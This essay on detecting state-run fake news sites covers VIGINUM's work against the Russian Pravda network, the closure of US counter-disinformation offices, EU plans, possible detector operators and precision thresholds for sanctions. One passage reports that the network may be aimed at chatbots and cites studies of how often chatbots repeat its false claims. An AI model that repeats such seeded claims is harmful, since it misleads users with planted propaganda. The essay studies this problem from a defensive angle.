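VIGINUM could gather this evidence without reading the articles. The sites' shared address and page structure pointed to one operator, their output was too large for a human newsroom, and their server was in Russia. However, a legitimate news aggregator also copies other people's articles automatically and may run dozens of national editions on one server. To distinguish this network from an aggregator, VIGINUM had to examine what it published, which praised Russia's invasion and disparaged Ukraine and its allies.

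According to Viginum, the report helped the government decide to denounce the network publicly. The operators still went on to add dozens of countries and languages, many as subdomains of news-pravda.com. Few people visit the sites, and some researchers suspect they are really aimed at chatbots. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time when asked about them. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found that chatbots did so in only 5% of answers, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered. The two teams used different questions and chatbots, so the rate probably depends heavily on what people ask.

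### What VIGINUM can do, and how fast

VIGINUM can publish its findings, warn candidates, pass evidence to the media regulator Arcom for investigations of platforms, and report sites and accounts to the companies that host them, but it cannot block a site or close an account. The SGDSN can also refer a case to prosecutors. Brillant said VIGINUM's findings are clues rather than proof, and it is up to other services, including the intelligence agencies, to formally establish who is responsible.

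Before the municipal elections of March 2026, the SGDSN set up a network of public bodies that met weekly and published a bulletin every Friday. IRIS (2026), a French research institute that interviewed VIGINUM's deputy head, counts four major campaigns during those elections. Roche said platforms removed fake accounts faster than usual, probably because they knew their response would become public. He also said few people saw the campaigns' material.

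French courts have an emergency power that VIGINUM lacks. Before a national election, a judge can rule within 48 hours on a request to stop misleading claims from spreading. The procedure doesn't cover other elections, so nobody could use it in March.

Brillant said that VIGINUM can link a new operation to a group it already knows in as little as six hours, but that an operation by an unfamiliar group may take two and a half months. The agency knows Storm-1516 (CopyCop) particularly well, having attributed 77 operations to the group by May 2025 and over 160 by April 2026.

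This difference has political consequences. During the municipal campaign, VIGINUM quickly attributed an attack on a centrist candidate in Paris to Storm-1516. It also detected operations against three candidates of the left-wing party La France insoumise, but had not named anyone responsible by late April. At the hearing, one of the party's MPs cited press reports that Israeli companies were behind them, and suggested that France finds it easier to accuse enemies than friends. Roche replied that investigating unfamiliar infrastructure takes longer. According to franceinfo's *Faux sites, accusations trompeuses contre des candidats* (2026), VIGINUM's report on the attacks came out in June, after the party had demanded it for weeks.

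Roche's explanation is plausible. An agency that has studied Russian infrastructure for years will expose Russian campaigns first, just as a classifier works best on the kinds of sites it was trained on. But political favouritism would produce much the same pattern, and outsiders can hardly tell the two explanations apart, which is a good reason for someone independent of the government to review such delays. The cabinet appoints Roche, who chairs the election network. He left open whether a more independent body should take over for the 2027 presidential election.

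Public Sénat's *Protéger face aux ingérences numériques étrangères* (2026) reports that by 20 October VIGINUM had already identified about a hundred operations aimed at that election. Senators were then examining a government bill to strengthen France's tools against foreign interference and thought it too weak, according to David (2026), in *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d'opérations » numériques d'ingérences étrangères*. Eight days later, Clavier (2026), in *« Dérive autoritaire »*, reported on a Senate vote to let an administrative authority block social media content that calls for violence or looting. Left-wing senators called this an authoritarian drift. The amendment does not cover fake newspapers, but a government that can already block one kind of content without a judge would find it easier to add another.

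### The American closures

The United States had several offices that did parts of VIGINUM's job, but it closed or cut most of them within months. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, shut down in December 2024 after Congress let its authority expire. In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the smaller office that had taken over its work. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025.

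CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, also lost much of its election work. Euromaidan Press' *The Register* (2025) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem significantly cut the agency's efforts against election disinformation, leaving state officials without federal support before the 2026 midterms.

The administration's main reason was free speech. Rubio accused the Global Engagement Center of spending millions of dollars to silence Americans. Bondi said that ending the task force would free resources for more urgent work and reduce the risk of "weaponization", meaning the use of law enforcement for political purposes. Noem said that CISA had strayed far from its mission.

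The complaint about the Global Engagement Center had some basis. The center gave $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that rates news sites for advertisers. In 2022 the index published a list of the ten riskiest American news sites, all conservative or libertarian, including the New York Post and Reason. The State Department said the grant had paid only for work abroad. Publishers could still reasonably object that their government was funding an organisation that discouraged companies from advertising with them.

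This is a good argument against a government rating domestic news sites, but a much weaker one for closing offices that investigate foreign agents. Critics, including the Global Engagement Center's former head James Rubin, called the closures unilateral disarmament. The 2024 seizure of Doppelganger's domains, for example, depended on FBI investigators. Companies such as OpenAI and Alethea did much of the public work on foreign campaigns before the 2026 midterms, but they can choose what to publish and have no duty to inform voters.

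VIGINUM exists by decree rather than by an act of parliament, so the next government could quickly abolish it with another decree.

### What the European Union plans

The European Commission presented its European Democracy Shield in November 2025. The plan includes a network of fact-checkers and a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where member states can share warnings and methods. In April 2026, *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen !*, from the French government's planning body, the Haut-Commissariat à la stratégie et au plan, supported the idea of a French and European shield.

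The centre's job is to help national agencies work together. Brillant told the MPs that France had insisted that the centre, unlike VIGINUM, should have no operational capacity, because monitoring a country's public debate is a matter of national security. He hopes the centre will persuade other countries to adopt the French definition, so that they act against behaviour instead of content. But that definition includes a judgement about content, which those countries would also have to make.

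Some French MPs distrust the plan for the opposite reason. Sylvie Josserand of the far-right Rassemblement National said it might protect Brussels from voters, and cited a VIGINUM report's estimate that false information takes up only 0.16% of the time the French spend on media. This low average weakens the case for drastic measures, though false information could still strongly affect a few people.

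The EU's main power is the Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest platforms and search engines to reduce risks to elections and lets the Commission fine those that don't. Roche wants the Commission to use the law more aggressively and called its efforts so far too little and too late. The law gives the Commission influence over whether people find a fake newspaper, but none over domain registration.

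### Five possible operators

A government agency is only one candidate for running a detector. The table compares it with four others.

| Operator | What it can see | What it can do | Accountability and appeals | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | Public pages and posts, tips from partners | Publish, warn, refer cases | Courts, parliament, data-protection authority | Its government may gain or lose from its findings |
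| Registry or registrar | Buyer's details, payments, the customer's other domains | Delay or suspend a whole domain | Contracts and courts, often with no quick appeal | Sales bring in money, while careful investigations cost it |
| DNS resolver | Which names its users look up | Block a name for its own users | Users can switch, but a publisher may never learn of the block | Security companies supply its blocklists or run it |
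| Search or AI company | Pages, links, clicks, prompts | Rank a site lower, stop citing it, close accounts | Mostly its own rules, plus EU law for the largest | It may sell ads on the sites or compete with publishers |
| Independent clearing house | What its members send it | Check reports and pass them on | Its own charter and its members | It depends on its funders |

DNS resolvers already block malware and phishing, so they could easily add a list of disinformation sites. Quad9, a non-profit resolver based in Switzerland, uses blocklists from many security companies and says that it doesn't store its users' IP addresses. When Sony sued to make it block a music-piracy site, Quad9 won on appeal in Germany in 2023. It argued that a resolver is too remote from a site to be responsible for what the site publishes, and the same argument would apply to a fake newspaper. DNS4EU, which began serving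 the public in 2025 with EU support, offers versions with and without filters. Offering this choice is the fairest way to use a resolver, because readers who want warnings about suspicious news sites can get them without imposing them on anyone else.

Search and AI companies have the best data and can cut off most of a site's readers without taking action against its domain, as Google appears to have done with Brown Brothers.

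An independent clearing house could solve some of these problems by separating detection from punishment. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain does this for images of child sexual abuse. Its analysts check reports, and internet providers use its list. Such images are far easier to define than disinformation, but the foundation has still made mistakes. In 2008 it listed a Wikipedia article because of an album cover, which disrupted access to Wikipedia for many British users, and it reversed the decision after four days. Because the Marlow Falls reporter would not have enough readers to make a mistake as obvious as it was with Wikipedia, a clearing house for news sites would have to notify publishers and offer them a quick appeal.

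Companies that sell monitoring have a conflict of interest whichever operator they supply. Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* advises governments to monitor domain registrations and to use threat-intelligence feeds, which the company sells. It also says that CopyCop has created more than 300 sites since early 2025. Euromaidan Press, summarising the same research, reports just over 200 new sites in 2025, and at least 300 in total when the earlier German batch is included. Recorded Future's investigations have been valuable and its advice may be right, but its marketing makes the number of new sites look about 50% larger. An operator that buys such a feed should test it on a sample of honest new publishers before acting on it.

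AFNIC's cooperation with VIGINUM is the most promising of these arrangements, because VIGINUM finds the sites but can't suspend them, while AFNIC can suspend them but checks only the registrant's identity. An independent clearing house in VIGINUM's place would be better, since a registry may hesitate to question a report from its own government. The clearing house would need secure funding and experienced investigators, and nobody has yet set one up for this purpose.

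### How certain each response should be

The precision a flag needs depends on what happens next. Let B be the benefit of acting against a real disinformation site and H the harm of doing the same to an innocent one. With precision p, acting on a flag does more good than harm if pB is greater than (1−p)H, which means

p > H / (B + H)

If wrongly punishing one honest newspaper is ten times as bad as leaving one fake newspaper alone, p has to be above 10/11, or 91%. The minimums below are therefore judgements about harm, and others may reasonably choose different ones. The last column gives the number of false alarms a detector could raise per million domains if it found 90 of the 100 disinformation sites among them.

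| Response | Minimum precision | False alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Private alert to an analyst | 1–5% | 8,910–1,710 |
| Watchlist shared among investigators | 50% | 90 |
| Public label | 90% | 10 |
| Lower ranking or loss of advertising | 95% | 5 |
| Suspension of the domain | 99% | 1 |

A private alert takes an analyst a few minutes to check and does not harm the publisher, so even the 5% precision of Hounsel and colleagues' classifier is good enough. A shared watchlist needs more care because other people may trust it without checking.

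How often a label must be right depends on its wording. "This site is nine days old and does not name its owner" is accurate whether or not the newspaper is honest, though it could still drive some readers away from an honest one. A "disinformation" label is an accusation, and if it were wrong half the time, readers would also learn to ignore it.

A small newspaper can close if it loses its advertising or its place in search results, and suspension is worse. A temporary delay is milder, so EURid's precision of about 72% is defensible for suspected spammers, who can end the delay by proving their identity. That precision would be too low for a newspaper founded three weeks before an election.

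The required precision also rises as the benefit B falls. Hardly anyone reads most of the fake newspapers described so far, so suspending one often achieves little. B is larger when a site is spreading a story to millions of people, but by then investigators have much more to examine than its infrastructure.

The best detectors covered here would raise 700 to 1,000 false alarms per million domains, so their scores alone could justify only a private alert. Reaching 90% precision or more requires an investigator who can connect a site to a known operator or show that its newsroom doesn't exist. Even at 99% precision, suspending all of VIGINUM's 120 French sites would take down about one honest publisher on average.
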